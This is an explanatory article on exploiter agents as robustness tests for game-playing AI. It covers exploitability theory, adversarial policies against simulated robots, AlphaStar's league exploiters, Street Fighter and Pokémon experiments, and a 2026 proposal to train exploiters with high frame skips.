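# Exploiter agents with unusual control settings as cheap robustness tests for game-playing AI

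## Game agents, exploiters and exploitability

An exploiter is an artificial agent that learns only to beat one particular opponent. Researchers use exploiters to look for weaknesses in game-playing programs. They take a trained program, called the *target agent* (or the victim in many papers), stop it from learning further, and train an exploiter against it for as long as their budget allows. If the exploiter ends up winning, the target has a weakness, no matter how many other opponents it has beaten. An exploiter normally has the same controls as any other player. A variant suggested in 2026 needs less compute and gives the exploiter worse controls, so that it decides very rarely and holds each action for a long time.

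### A fighting game as a learning problem

*Street Fighter II* is a two-player game from the early 1990s in which characters try to knock each other out with punches, kicks and special moves. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) turned it and four other fighting games into a test bed for learning programs. The agent sees roughly what a human player sees, as a stack of several recent colour screen images, each shrunk to 128 by 100 pixels. It responds with a choice among eight movements and six kinds of attack, or with a ready-made special move. The agent's *policy*, the rule that leads from images to actions, is in practice a neural network that gives every available action a probability.

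One round of fighting is an *episode*. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened, here +1 for the winner of the round and −1 for the loser. The game is *zero-sum* because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Li, Ding and colleagues found that their agents learned poorly from a single reward at the end of each round, so during training they also rewarded damage dealt and penalised damage taken. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent plays many episodes, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. Most work on exploiters uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can shift in one adjustment.

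An agent can train against the game's *built-in bots*, which are scripted opponents that never learn. The usual alternative is *self-play*, in which an agent plays against itself or its own past versions, so its opponents improve as it does. This can work very well. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning and losing at an online strategy game. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. But an agent trained by self-play can also overfit to its current opponent and forget how to beat older ones, a well-known fault that *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions in passing.

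### How a winning record can hide a losing matchup

A win rate is an average over the opponents an agent happened to face. An agent that always beats 99 members of a pool of 100 and always loses to the other one has a 99% win rate, but an adversary would send only the one that beats it.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average, it breaks even against a uniformly random player, as any policy does, and against someone who always plays rock. It gains 0.25 points a round against someone who always plays scissors. In a tournament of such players, the agent does not lose on average, and its average score rises with the share of scissors players. But a player who always chooses paper beats the agent in half the rounds, ties in a quarter and loses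 in a quarter, gaining an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round for as long as the agent keeps the same strategy.

The player who always plays paper is not good at rock-paper-scissors, since anyone who always plays scissors beats it every time. It still counts as an exploiter because its strategy beats this particular opponent, and an exploiter doesn't have to beat any others.

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) describes the same cyclic structure in fighting games, where movements and attacks counter one another in loops, so a player who commits to a single option is easy to exploit. The paper compares agents trained by four methods on *Footsies*, a simplified fighting game, both in direct matches and against exploiters. Agents trained with EMAgnet came out ahead of both versions of PPO in direct matches, but the exploiters trained against them earned the highest rewards.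 The evidence is fairly weak, because after correction for multiple comparisons, EMAgnet differed significantly only from PFSP, a method that draws its training opponents mostly from stored past versions of the agent that still beat the current one.

The best Street Fighter agent in *FightLadder* was trained with *league training*, a form of self-play with a population of agents. Some of these are exploiters, which find strategies that the main agent must learn to counter. Playing on the left side, the best agent reached an Elo rating of 1682, the highest of any agent on that side, compared with 1395 for the built-in bots. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Li, Ding and colleagues then trained a new PPO agent against it alone, and the new agent won about 94% of the time. Human players also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with a simple strategy of a defensive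 posture and well-timed low kicks.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory has exact terms for all this. Write π for the target's policy and σ for the policy of whoever plays against it, and let *u*(σ, π) be that opponent's average reward per episode. A *best response* to π is a policy that makes this reward as large as possible:

BR(π) = argmax over σ of *u*(σ, π)

Constant paper is the best response to the rock-heavy agent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing policy alone. In a finite two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the same average reward, the *value* of the game. Call it *v*, counted from the opponent's side. *Exploitability* is what a best response earns beyond that value:

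expl(π) = max over σ of *u*(σ, π) − *v*

Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, so the rock-heavy agent's exploitability is 0.25. An agent that plays each option a third of the time has exploitability 0, because no opponent can average more than nothing against it. An agent that always plays rock has exploitability 1, the maximum. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the same game to explain how naive self-play goes wrong: each new policy counters the last one, the learner goes round in circles, and whatever policy it stops on may be as exploitable as a policy can be. (Their experiments were kinder to self-play than this suggests. With careful tuning, PPO and its relatives did at least as well as the specialised methods they tried.)

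In rock-paper-scissors the two players are interchangeable, which is why the value is zero. Where one seat has an advantage, *v* may be unknown. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use a standard way round this, which is to average over both seats. The value for player 1 is minus the value for player 2, so the two cancel, and for a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ what remains is

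expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max over σ of *u*₁(σ, π₂) + max over σ of *u*₂(π₁, σ) ]

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the average rewards of players 1 and 2. Nothing in this formula requires anyone to have solved the game.

Papers report exploitability in different units. *FightLadder* uses the exploiter's win rate, so an agent that nobody can exploit has an exploitability of 50%, not zero. If a win earns +1, a loss earns −1 and there are no draws, a win rate of *p* equals an average reward of 2*p* − 1, so the 94% above is equivalent to 0.88 out of a maximum of 1.

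Exploitability also measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability, even though the first is clearly better. The researchers propose looking at how hard the exploit was to learn, for instance how much training the exploiter needed.

### Freezing the target

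Finding an equilibrium is difficult partly because each player's best policy depends on the other's, and in self-play both keep moving. Freezing one of them removes that difficulty. Suppose the game is in state *s*, the exploiter chooses action *a*, the target chooses action *b*, and the rules lead to the next state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*). A frozen target chooses *b* with a fixed probability π(*b* | *s*). Summing over its possible choices gives

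P_π(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π(*b* | *s*) · P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*)

and the target's action has dropped out of the left-hand side. From the exploiter's seat the target is now one more source of chance with fixed odds, like a die or a shuffled deck. What remains is an ordinary learning problem with a single learner, known as a Markov decision process, and PPO or any other standard algorithm can go to work on it. Training against a built-in bot is the same kind of problem, since the bot never changes either.

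Hidden information makes the problem slightly harder, because a poker player's choices depend on cards the opponent cannot see. There is still only one learner, as Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) note in *DREAM*, but it sees only part of the state. The exploiter also does not need to see the target's actions. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that a learner which never observes its opponent's actions cannot separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits, so it learns a model of the game against that one opponent. That model is enough for an exploiter, because it only ever plays that opponent.

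### Exact figures in small games, lower bounds in large ones

In a small enough game, a computer can find the exact best response by working through every possible line of play. The standard examples are two miniature poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of both to score new algorithms by their exact exploitability. Leduc has a deck of six cards and, by Rudolph and colleagues' count, 936 information states, which are distinct situations from a player's point of view. Each player gets one private card and bets, then a shared card appears and the players bet again. In a showdown, a player whose card matches the shared one wins, and if neither matches, the higher card wins.

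Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker for 100,000 episodes with A2C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. An exact calculation showed that a best response could take 4.78 points a game from the agent, summed over the two seats, slightly more than the 4.74 it could take from a player that acts at random.

Computing exploitability exactly also reveals weaknesses that come from testing against a fixed set of opponents. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), by Li, Schultz and colleagues, an automated search evolved game-playing programs, selecting them by their results against a series of fixed opponents. One selected component guesses the opponent's hidden cards, and adding it raised exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.91 to 1.21.

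Researchers can now compute exploitability exactly for games larger than poker with a six-card deck. Software by Rudolph and colleagues does this for five games with roughly 6 to 27 million information states, in about 30 to 90 seconds each. These games are still tiny by most standards. One example is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. Timbers and colleagues estimate that two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, is barely within reach. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, far too many for an exhaustive calculation. For such games, researchers often use head-to-head matches instead. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports exploitability for Leduc and other small games but only head-to-head results for Battleship and no-limit hold'em, and such results can fail to reveal a bad matchup.

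A trained exploiter is the other way out. Training produces some policy, call it σ̂, and σ̂ is one of the policies over which the maximum in the definition runs. It can't beat that maximum, so

*u*(σ̂, π) − *v* ≤ expl(π)

This holds whichever algorithm produced σ̂ and however badly training went, so the exploiter's gain is a *lower bound* on the target's exploitability. If an exploiter gains 0.6 points an episode, the target's exploitability is at least 0.6. If it gains nothing, exploitability could still be anything, because training may have missed a better exploiter. McDonald and colleagues attach this caveat to their *Footsies* results, for which they trained three PPO exploiters with different random starting points against each agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, also treats its exploiters' scores as lower bounds, and uses a separate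 exploiter for each position at the table.

Where the exact exploitability is available, one can check how loose the bound is. In Leduc, the neural-network exploiters of Timbers and colleagues recovered 93% of the exact figure for the A2C agent and 86% for the random player. They did worse in a far larger game, two-player Texas hold'em with a restricted choice of bets, against a very simple bot that calls every bet whatever its cards. A perfect opponent would win 2.33 big blinds a game from this bot (the big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit). The learned exploiter won 1.61, nearly a third less.

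Measured gains also carry sampling error because they come from a finite number of games. Steinberger and colleagues ran a million hands between the agent and the exploiter, which left an uncertainty of about 0.005 big blinds per hand. Playing more games reduces this error but doesn't make up for a poor exploiter.

### Frame skip and the May 2026 proposal

*Street Fighter II* runs at 60 frames a second, and learning agents seldom make a decision on every frame. *Frame skip* is the number of frames an agent keeps to an action before deciding again. A frame skip of 4, a common value in deep reinforcement learning, means 15 decisions a second, and *FightLadder*'s default of 8 means 7.5. At a frame skip of 60, the agent decides once a second and can't react to anything in between.

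A slow exploiter still gives a valid lower bound on exploitability. An exploiter at frame skip 4 can do anything that one at frame skip 60 can, by repeating each action fifteen times. The slow exploiter therefore chooses from a smaller set of policies, and the best policy in that set cannot do better than the best in the larger one. If the slow exploiter wins, it has found a real weakness.

In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (May 2026), Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers proposed training exploiters with "seemingly excessively high frame-skip values" as a low-effort test of how robust or exploitable an agent is. They had noticed that agents deciding as rarely as once a second could beat a built-in bot by repeating the same few actions, and they argued that coarse control makes such strategies easier to learn. They left the proposal for future work and trained agents only against built-in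 bots, not against learned agents.

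## How an exploiter is trained against a frozen agent

The May 2026 proposal changes one setting, the frame skip, in a procedure that researchers have used since at least 2019 on simulated robots, video games and card games. The steps are much the same everywhere, but differences in how people carry them out affect what an exploiter's win rate means.

### The steps

The tester first freezes the target. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that engineers working on safety-critical systems normally freeze a model after validating it, in case further training introduces new faults. If the target searches ahead before it moves, the tester also has to fix the amount of search, since the same network with a larger search budget is a different opponent.

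The tester then decides how much access to give the exploiter. It can play the target and learn from the results. It can also query the target's network to see which moves it favours in a given position, as some exploiters of the Go program KataGo do while they plan. Or the tester can use the target's weights, for instance by starting the exploiter as a copy of the target. Gleave and colleagues allowed only play. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, attacked a card-playing agent whose weights anyone can download, but used only techniques that also work when the target's network is hidden. A win without access to the network is more worrying, because anyone who can play the target often enough could repeat it.

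The exploiter also needs a starting policy. A randomly initialised network is the simplest choice, but it may lose every game against a strong target, leaving PPO with no successful play to reinforce. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) avoid this in competitive Pokémon with *behaviour cloning*, training a network on recorded games to predict what the player did next. Their cloned policy won only 4, 5 and 13 games out of 100 against three of the four agents they went on to exploit, but even a few wins give PPO some successful play to reinforce. Another remedy is to reward partial success, such as damage dealt. However, an exploiter that starts by imitating people may never find the strange strategies that work best.

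Training an exploiter uses ordinary reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues ran PPO for 20 million time steps, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie. This took about eight hours on four processor cores, not including the time spent tuning PPO's settings, which they chose partly by hand and partly by trying 100 random combinations on two of their games.

Training usually stops when the exploiter's win rate levels off, but there is no agreed rule for recognising when it has. Gleave and colleagues chose 20 million steps after seeing that longer training added little. Haluška and Schmid ended a run once the average of its last five evaluations passed 75%, or after 1,000 iterations. Passing such a threshold shows that the target has a weakness, but stopping there can end the run while the exploiter is still improving, so the final win rate may understate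 the target's exploitability.

Finally, the tester measures the finished exploiter on fresh games. Win rates from training are noisy, so the best of them tends to be too high. If an exploiter's true win rate is 50%, and the tester takes the best of ten evaluations of 100 games each, the best score will average nearly 58%. The tester can still choose the best exploiter, because exploitability is defined by the best opponent. Gleave and colleagues trained five for each target, from different random seeds, and kept the strongest. But the final figure should come from games that weren't used to choose the exploiter. The result also depends on whether the exploiter samples its actions at random, as in training, or always takes the most probable one, as Haluška and Schmid's did in evaluation.

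### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters in four games between simulated robots, against agents that other researchers had already trained by self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Each exploiter trained for less than 3% as long as its target. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker, also trained by self-play, won 47% of games against the runner. The exploiter, playing as the blocker, won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over, although the two never touched.

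Much the same happened in a penalty shoot-out, where the exploiter played in goal. In sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses at once. The exploiter learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring, according to AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020). One of the three sumo targets fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the exploiters won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents managed. The sumo results also depend on a rule change. In the original game, a fall before any contact was a tie, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a win for the player still standing.

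Security researchers call an exploiter of this kind an *adversarial policy*. It makes only legal moves, and it wins because they lead the target into blunders. The exploiter's particular positions mattered, since being unusual was not enough to beat targets that had trained only against opponents trying to play properly. The researchers also tried an opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force, and both won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in sumo. They did win 30% to 50% of penalty shoot-outs, presumably because the kicker often misses without any help from the goalkeeper.

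The most informative test blinded the runner to its opponent by always giving its network the same typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. This handicapped the runner against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the exploiter, however, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The exploiter had therefore been winning because of how the runner's network reacted to seeing it, and was hardly obstructing the runner.

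This also means the game has a cycle, like rock-paper-scissors. The exploiter beats the sighted runner, the blinded runner beats the exploiter, and the sighted runner does better than the blinded one against a normal opponent. Few people would expect a cycle in a game about running past an opponent, because the better athlete should win.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a target is easier to confuse when more of its input describes the opponent. In sumo, the exploiters did much worse against four-legged, ant-like robots, whose input includes 15 numbers for the opponent's joint positions, than against human-like robots, whose input includes 24. This is thin evidence for the explanation, because the two kinds of robot differ in many other ways, and a four-legged body is presumably harder to topple.

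The obvious repair is to train the target against its exploiter. In *You Shall Not Pass*, this cut the exploiter's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against a mixture of the two opponents worked better, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers then froze the repaired runners and trained new exploiters against them. These won at least as often as the first exploiter had, but by lying where the runner would trip over them. Retraining may therefore have removed the runner's confusion and left a more ordinary weakness.

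Gleave told MIT Technology Review that researchers in deep reinforcement learning were not evaluating their policies comprehensively enough. Developers test image classifiers on new images, but they usually test game agents in the same environment they trained them in, often against the same sort of opponent.

### Exploiters inside AlphaStar's training

Exploiters helped train AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game *StarCraft II* that reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by trying to expose that player's flaws, and who don't need to beat anyone else.

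Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of twelve learning agents in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. All twelve started from policies that imitated human games. Three were main agents, one for each race in the game. Three *main exploiters* trained only against the main agents. Six *league exploiters* trained against all the past players in the league to find strategies that none of them could handle.

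A main exploiter that was winning less than 20% of its games could practise against earlier versions of the main agents, mostly ones near its own level, until it was good enough to learn from the current ones. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a frozen copy of it as a new opponent. The exploiter then restarted from the imitation policy, which encouraged it to find something different. The main agents played half their games against the league's stored players, favouring those that beat them. Up to another 15% of their games were against past main exploiters and old opponents they could no longer beat. The process took 44 days and produced almost 900 stored players.

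Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* describes a match in which AlphaStar deliberately left a gap in a defensive wall of buildings and plugged it with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals said the main agents learned this through reinforcement learning in general but "especially" from the exploiters, which had punished imperfect walls.

Unlike Gleave's exploiters, these trained while the main agents kept learning, so a main exploiter's win rate at any moment was not a careful measurement of how exploitable any agent was. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main exploiters became less successful over time, and they take this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. That is reasonable, but the exploiters had limited time to find each weakness, and an opponent with more time might have found more. AlphaStar also played people under anonymous accounts, but Vinyals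 and colleagues say these matches don't directly measure how well it would withstand repeated play by someone trying to exploit it.

### Street Fighter and Pokémon

*FightLadder* applied the frozen test to agents from several training methods, including a version of AlphaStar's league. Li and colleagues took the highest-rated agent from each method on each side of the screen, froze it, and trained a PPO exploiter on the other side until its win rate converged. They repeated this with three random seeds. Every exploiter used the same algorithm and settings, so the comparison was fair at least in that no target faced a better-equipped opponent.

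The methods differ mainly in which opponents the agent trains against. In independent PPO, two learners train against each other's current version. Two-timescale PPO is the same except that one learner learns much more slowly. In fictitious self-play, the agent faces all its past opponents equally often. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), it faces a mixture of past opponents, set by solving for an equilibrium among the stored agents. The last row of the table shows the agent that the other methods started from, which trained only against the hardest built-in bot.

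| Training method | Elo of target (left / right side) | Exploiter's win rate (target on left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Independent PPO | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale PPO | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PPO against a built-in bot | – | 99% / 99% |

The agents' Elo ratings run from 919 to 1682, but every exploiter won at least 88% of its games. The contrast is most striking on the right-hand side, where PSRO's agent had the highest rating, 1517, and the two-timescale agent had the lowest, 919. That 598-point gap gives PSRO's agent about 31 times better odds of beating any given opponent. Yet exploiters beat the two agents 88% and 90% of the time, a difference well within the spread of about 5 percentage points between seeds.

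Li and colleagues conclude that training against other learners makes an agent more robust, since nearly all such agents did a little better than the one trained only against a built-in bot. The gain is small for the effort. League training used about 650 million steps on the left side, compared with 46 million for independent PPO, yet exploiters still had a 94% win rate against the league-trained agent and 96% against the PPO agent. The win rates are also too close to 100% to rank the agents. Ding, a FightLadder co-author, reports the same two sets of figures in a doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so the thesis does not add a second measurement.

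The result was even more lopsided in Pokémon. In the official tournament format, each player brings a team of six creatures, selects four for the battle, and fights with two at a time. Angliss and colleagues trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams and took the agent with the highest Elo rating from each set. The one-team agent won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. They then trained exploiters, starting from the cloned policy, and after 3 million steps the exploiters won about 100% of games against all four agents.

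A 100% win rate is the highest possible lower bound on exploitability. However, Angliss and colleagues define exploitability as the highest win rate over pairings of teams, so for an agent that plays 30 teams, the figure describes its worst matchup and may be a poor guide to the average one. The exploiters also started from the same cloned policy that the strongest agents had been trained from. The weakness is still real, but an exploiter that started from a different policy might have needed longer to find it. Similarly, on a smaller scale, strong human players lost to the one-team agent at first but learned to beat it after enough games in a row.

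### Beating ByteRL at cards

*Legends of Code and Magic* is a two-player card game that researchers created for AI competitions. In its newer version, the program generates 120 new cards before each game. Each player drafts a 30-card deck from them, then battles to reduce the other's health to zero. An agent called ByteRL won the 2022 competition by a large margin, and its counterpart for the commercial game *Hearthstone* beat one of China's top ten players. ByteRL chooses each move with a single pass through a neural network, without searching ahead.

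Haluška and Schmid attacked only ByteRL's play in the battle. ByteRL drafted the exploiter's deck, so the exploiter always had good cards. They first recorded more than 125,000 matches between two copies of ByteRL, some 3.5 million decisions, and trained a network to predict its moves. Leaving out decisions to pass, which are frequent and carry little information, raised this imitator's win rate against ByteRL by almost 7 percentage points. Larger networks overfitted. The best imitator had two modestly sized hidden layers and, unlike ByteRL, no memory of earlier turns. It still won 42.4% of 1,000 matches against ByteRL.

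They then fine-tuned the imitator with PPO, rewarding only wins and losses. They controlled the difficulty by restricting the game to a fixed number of card pools, from 32 to 1,024. For comparison, they also trained exploiters from randomly initialized networks. The table gives win rates in the last evaluation round, averaged over five runs.

| Number of card pools | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
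|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter starts as an imitator | 90.4% | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 54.2% |
| Exploiter starts at random | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 72.0% | 53.3% | 41.8% |

On the smaller sets, imitation mainly sped up training. Exploiters that started at random took more than twice as long to reach a 75% win rate. On 512 and 1,024 pools, exploiters that started from imitation beat ByteRL, while those that started at random roughly drew level or lost. With 1,024 pools, the random starters didn't reach the 42.4% that imitation had achieved before fine-tuning.

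The top row is weak evidence that ByteRL is safe in the full game, where the cards are always new. In principle, more pools shouldn't protect it. An exploiter sees its cards, so an ideal one could play a separate best response for each pool, and its average win rate would be about as high over 1,024 typical pools as over 32. The fall from 90% to 54% more likely reflects how much a small network can learn in 1,000 iterations. As the game gets bigger, the lower bound on ByteRL's exploitability becomes looser, while the exploitability itself probably stays about the same. However, a practical attack on the full game would need an exploiter that beats ByteRL on cards the exploiter has never seen, and Haluška and Schmid did not train one.

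*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) repeated the attack in September 2026, again on 32 card pools. The new exploiter's win rate peaked at 97.0% and averaged 90.1% over its last five evaluations. The original figure was 90.4%, but the close match is partly luck. Haluška and Schmid averaged five runs that they had stopped early, while Rubin let one run continue until it levelled off. Both experiments support the main finding that ByteRL loses about nine games in ten to an opponent trained against it.

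Rubin was mainly interested in a different kind of player for the same game, one that searches. Before each turn, it draws up several plans and generates a number of possible "worlds", which are guesses about the opponent's hidden cards. It plays out each plan and one reply by the opponent in every world, scores the results with a neural network, and follows the plan with the best average score. Game theorists know this method is flawed, because it evaluates each world as if all the cards were face up. An agent that uses it might win more ordinary matches but be easier to exploit, so Rubin ran the same attack on two versions.

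The exploiters did worse against both. Their win rates levelled off at 61.9% against a version that imagined 16 worlds and at 69.3% against one that imagined 64, with peaks of 65.0% and 74.5%. In ordinary matches the search agents had looked little better than ByteRL, beating it in 50.5% and 56.6% of games. Players that were nearly level with each other therefore differed by 21 to 28 points against a trained exploiter. (The head-to-head and exploiter runs used somewhat different settings, so the figures for each agent don't describe exactly the same configuration.)

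This is good evidence that search made the attack harder, but weaker evidence about how much safer the agents are, partly because Rubin ran the attack only once on each. The agent with more search was 7.4 points more exploitable than the other. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more search brings more safety. Rubin did not attack the strongest agent, which simulates up to 384 worlds, but suspects that it is more exploitable. The search agents also knew exactly which cards were in the exploiter's deck, which they wouldn't know in the competition. An exploiter that levels off at 62% may also only have reached the limit of what this attack can learn. A search agent's reactions to small changes in position are harder to predict than a single network's, and an exploiter that also searched might do better.

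### A target that became harder to exploit

Liar's Poker is a rare case in which more training clearly helped. Players hold hidden digits and bid on how many of one digit there are in all the hands together, until nobody believes the latest bid. *Beyond Reasoning* froze its agent at many points in training and trained new exploiters against each version. The exploiters trained for a million steps with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. In the three-player game, one exploiter faced two copies of the frozen agent.

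The exploiters won about 1.0 units a round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against the versions trained longest. A player who made a successful bid in every round would win 2. The seat made no material difference to these results. The researchers regularly evaluated each exploiter over 1,000 rounds with its random exploration switched off, and averaged the last ten evaluations to reduce noise.

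Since every exploiter had the same algorithm and budget, the decline shows that the agent became harder for this kind of exploiter to beat. The scores are still only lower bounds. A network with hidden layers four times as large did no better, but the researchers trained it with the same algorithm.

In the two-player game, the final agent won 44% of 1,000 hands against an exploiter that had trained only against it. The agent had won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players with decades of experience, so the exploiter did only slightly better than they did. With so few hands against humans, the difference could be chance.

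## The Street Fighter experiment behind the proposal

Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers wanted to find out whether a fighting-game agent could learn how long to hold each action as well as which action to take, rather than to test robustness. Researchers usually fix the interval between decisions in advance. An agent that decides on every frame reacts faster than any human could, while one that decides rarely needs less computation but responds slowly. An agent that controlled its own timing might react quickly in dangerous moments and save computation in quiet ones. In practice, their agents still won while mostly choosing to decide slowly.

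### Ryu against the computer

The researchers ran *Street Fighter II: Special Champion Edition* in the FightLadder environment. The agents played the character Ryu, and in the main experiments they fought a built-in bot that also played Ryu. Each agent trained with PPO for 10 million steps and then played 100 games.

FightLadder makes special moves, such as Ryu's fireball, much easier for agents than for human players, who have to enter several joystick positions and button presses in quick succession. Li and colleagues found that their agents struggled to learn these sequences, so FightLadder also offers each special move as a single action. This matters most at high frame skips, because an agent that holds one joystick position for a whole second cannot enter a rapid sequence. Without the single-action moves, the slowest agents would have lost some of the game's most powerful attacks.

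Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of setting the frame skip. They fixed it, drew it at random, or let the agent choose it each time it chose an action. For the last of these they had to change the policy network's *heads*, the final layers that turn its internal calculations into probabilities. They tried two designs. With separate heads, one head chooses the action *a* and another chooses the frame skip *k*. If the two choose independently, the probability of a pair in state *s* is

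π(*a*, *k* | *s*) = π_action(*a* | *s*) · π_skip(*k* | *s*)

A combined head gives every pair of action and frame skip its own probability. With 50 actions and 10 frame skips, separate heads would need 60 outputs in total and a combined head would need 500. The combined head can mix short kicks with long blocks in the same situation, whereas independent heads that did this would also produce long kicks and short blocks. This difference hardly matters for an agent that always does the same thing in a given situation.

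### Slower agents won more often

The results for fixed frame skips were as follows.

| Frame skip | Decisions per second | Win rate over 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 74% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 89% |
| 16 | 3.75 | 100% |
| 60 | 1 | 100% |

Agents that chose their own frame skips could match the better fixed settings but did not improve on them, though a result of 100% left no room for improvement. With 100 games, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for the 74% and 3 for the 89%, so luck in the evaluation games is unlikely to explain the trend. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies.

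The comparison may also favour the slow agents because of how training steps are counted. Reinforcement learning software normally counts one decision as one step. If these runs followed that convention, 10 million steps gave the agent at frame skip 4 about eight days of game time and the agent at frame skip 60 about 116 days, fifteen times as much for the same number of decisions. Making fewer decisions per hour of play saves computing time when the neural network uses most of it, but saves much less when the game itself is slow to run.

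The winning strategies were crude: agents repeated a single action, often one special move, or alternated among a few. The agents that controlled their own timing chose high frame skips regardless of the distance between the fighters or how much health each had left. An agent that used its timing to react would presumably decide more often when the opponent was close enough to hit it, but these agents had found strategies that worked without reacting. Nguyen and colleagues think holding actions for longer makes such strategies easier to learn.

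The design of the game's bots helps to explain why repetition works. A programmer who reverse-engineered the original arcade version found that its computer fighters play from small scripts, according to Kotaku Australia. The game picks a script to suit the opponent and the circumstances, such as an approaching fireball. One of Ryu's easier routines is to throw three fireballs and, if all three hit and leave the player dizzy, run up and throw the player. The bots are not slow. As Game Developer also reports, they can respond to a player's move before its first frame appears on the screen, and their own special moves never fail. But a bot that picks its response from a short list is likely to answer the same attack in much the same way each time. If the answer is a bad one, an agent can go on profiting from it until the round ends. (*Special Champion Edition* is a later version, so its scripts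 may differ in detail.)

### A different trick for each character

The agents that had learned to beat Ryu did poorly against characters they had not faced before. Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by *fine-tuning*, or training an existing agent further on something new. They began with an agent that had separate heads and chose frame skips between 4 and 16. They adapted it to each new character separately (single fine-tuning) and also trained one agent against the characters in turn (sequential fine-tuning).

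| Opponent | Single fine-tuning | Sequential fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Guile | 100% | 100% |
| Ken | 5% | 35% |
| Chun-Li | 100% | 40% |
| Zangief | 90% | 100% |
| Dhalsim | 35% | 75% |
| E. Honda | 80% | 100% |
| Blanka | 100% | 85% |
| Balrog | 95% | 30% |
| Vega | 20% | 95% |
| Sagat | 5% | 15% |
| M. Bison | 10% | 15% |

Neither method is clearly better. Sequential fine-tuning had the higher average, 63% against 58%, and did better against seven characters but worse against three. Vega went from 20% to 95%, and Balrog from 95% to 30%. Every per-character figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 games per character, but a sample that small doesn't explain differences this large.

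Agents trained from scratch reached 100% against every character, so something about starting from the Ryu-trained agent, rather than the strength of the opponents, caused the difficulty with Ken, Sagat and Bison. At any point in training, the agent relied overwhelmingly on one special move, and which move it favoured changed with the opponent. PPO learns only from actions the policy tries, so an agent that almost always picks one move gets little evidence about the others. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, describe this problem in general terms and avoid it by rewarding their agents for keeping some randomness. FightLadder's standard PPO settings include no such reward. If Nguyen and colleagues kept those settings, a fine-tuned agent may have been stuck with a habit that suited its previous opponent.

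A single agent can learn to beat the whole cast. Li and colleagues trained one for about 200 million steps, matching it more often against the opponents that beat it most. The agent won nearly all its matches against each of the 12 characters and completed the full game, with its rising difficulty, more than 60% of the time. It used ordinary button presses. Adding ready-made special moves brought no significant improvement, and Li and colleagues remark that constant use of special moves leaves an agent vulnerable. The later study set a different task, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the two results. An agent that has to beat 12 characters with one policy needs some defence, while an agent that faces one character only needs to find a move which that character's script handles badly.

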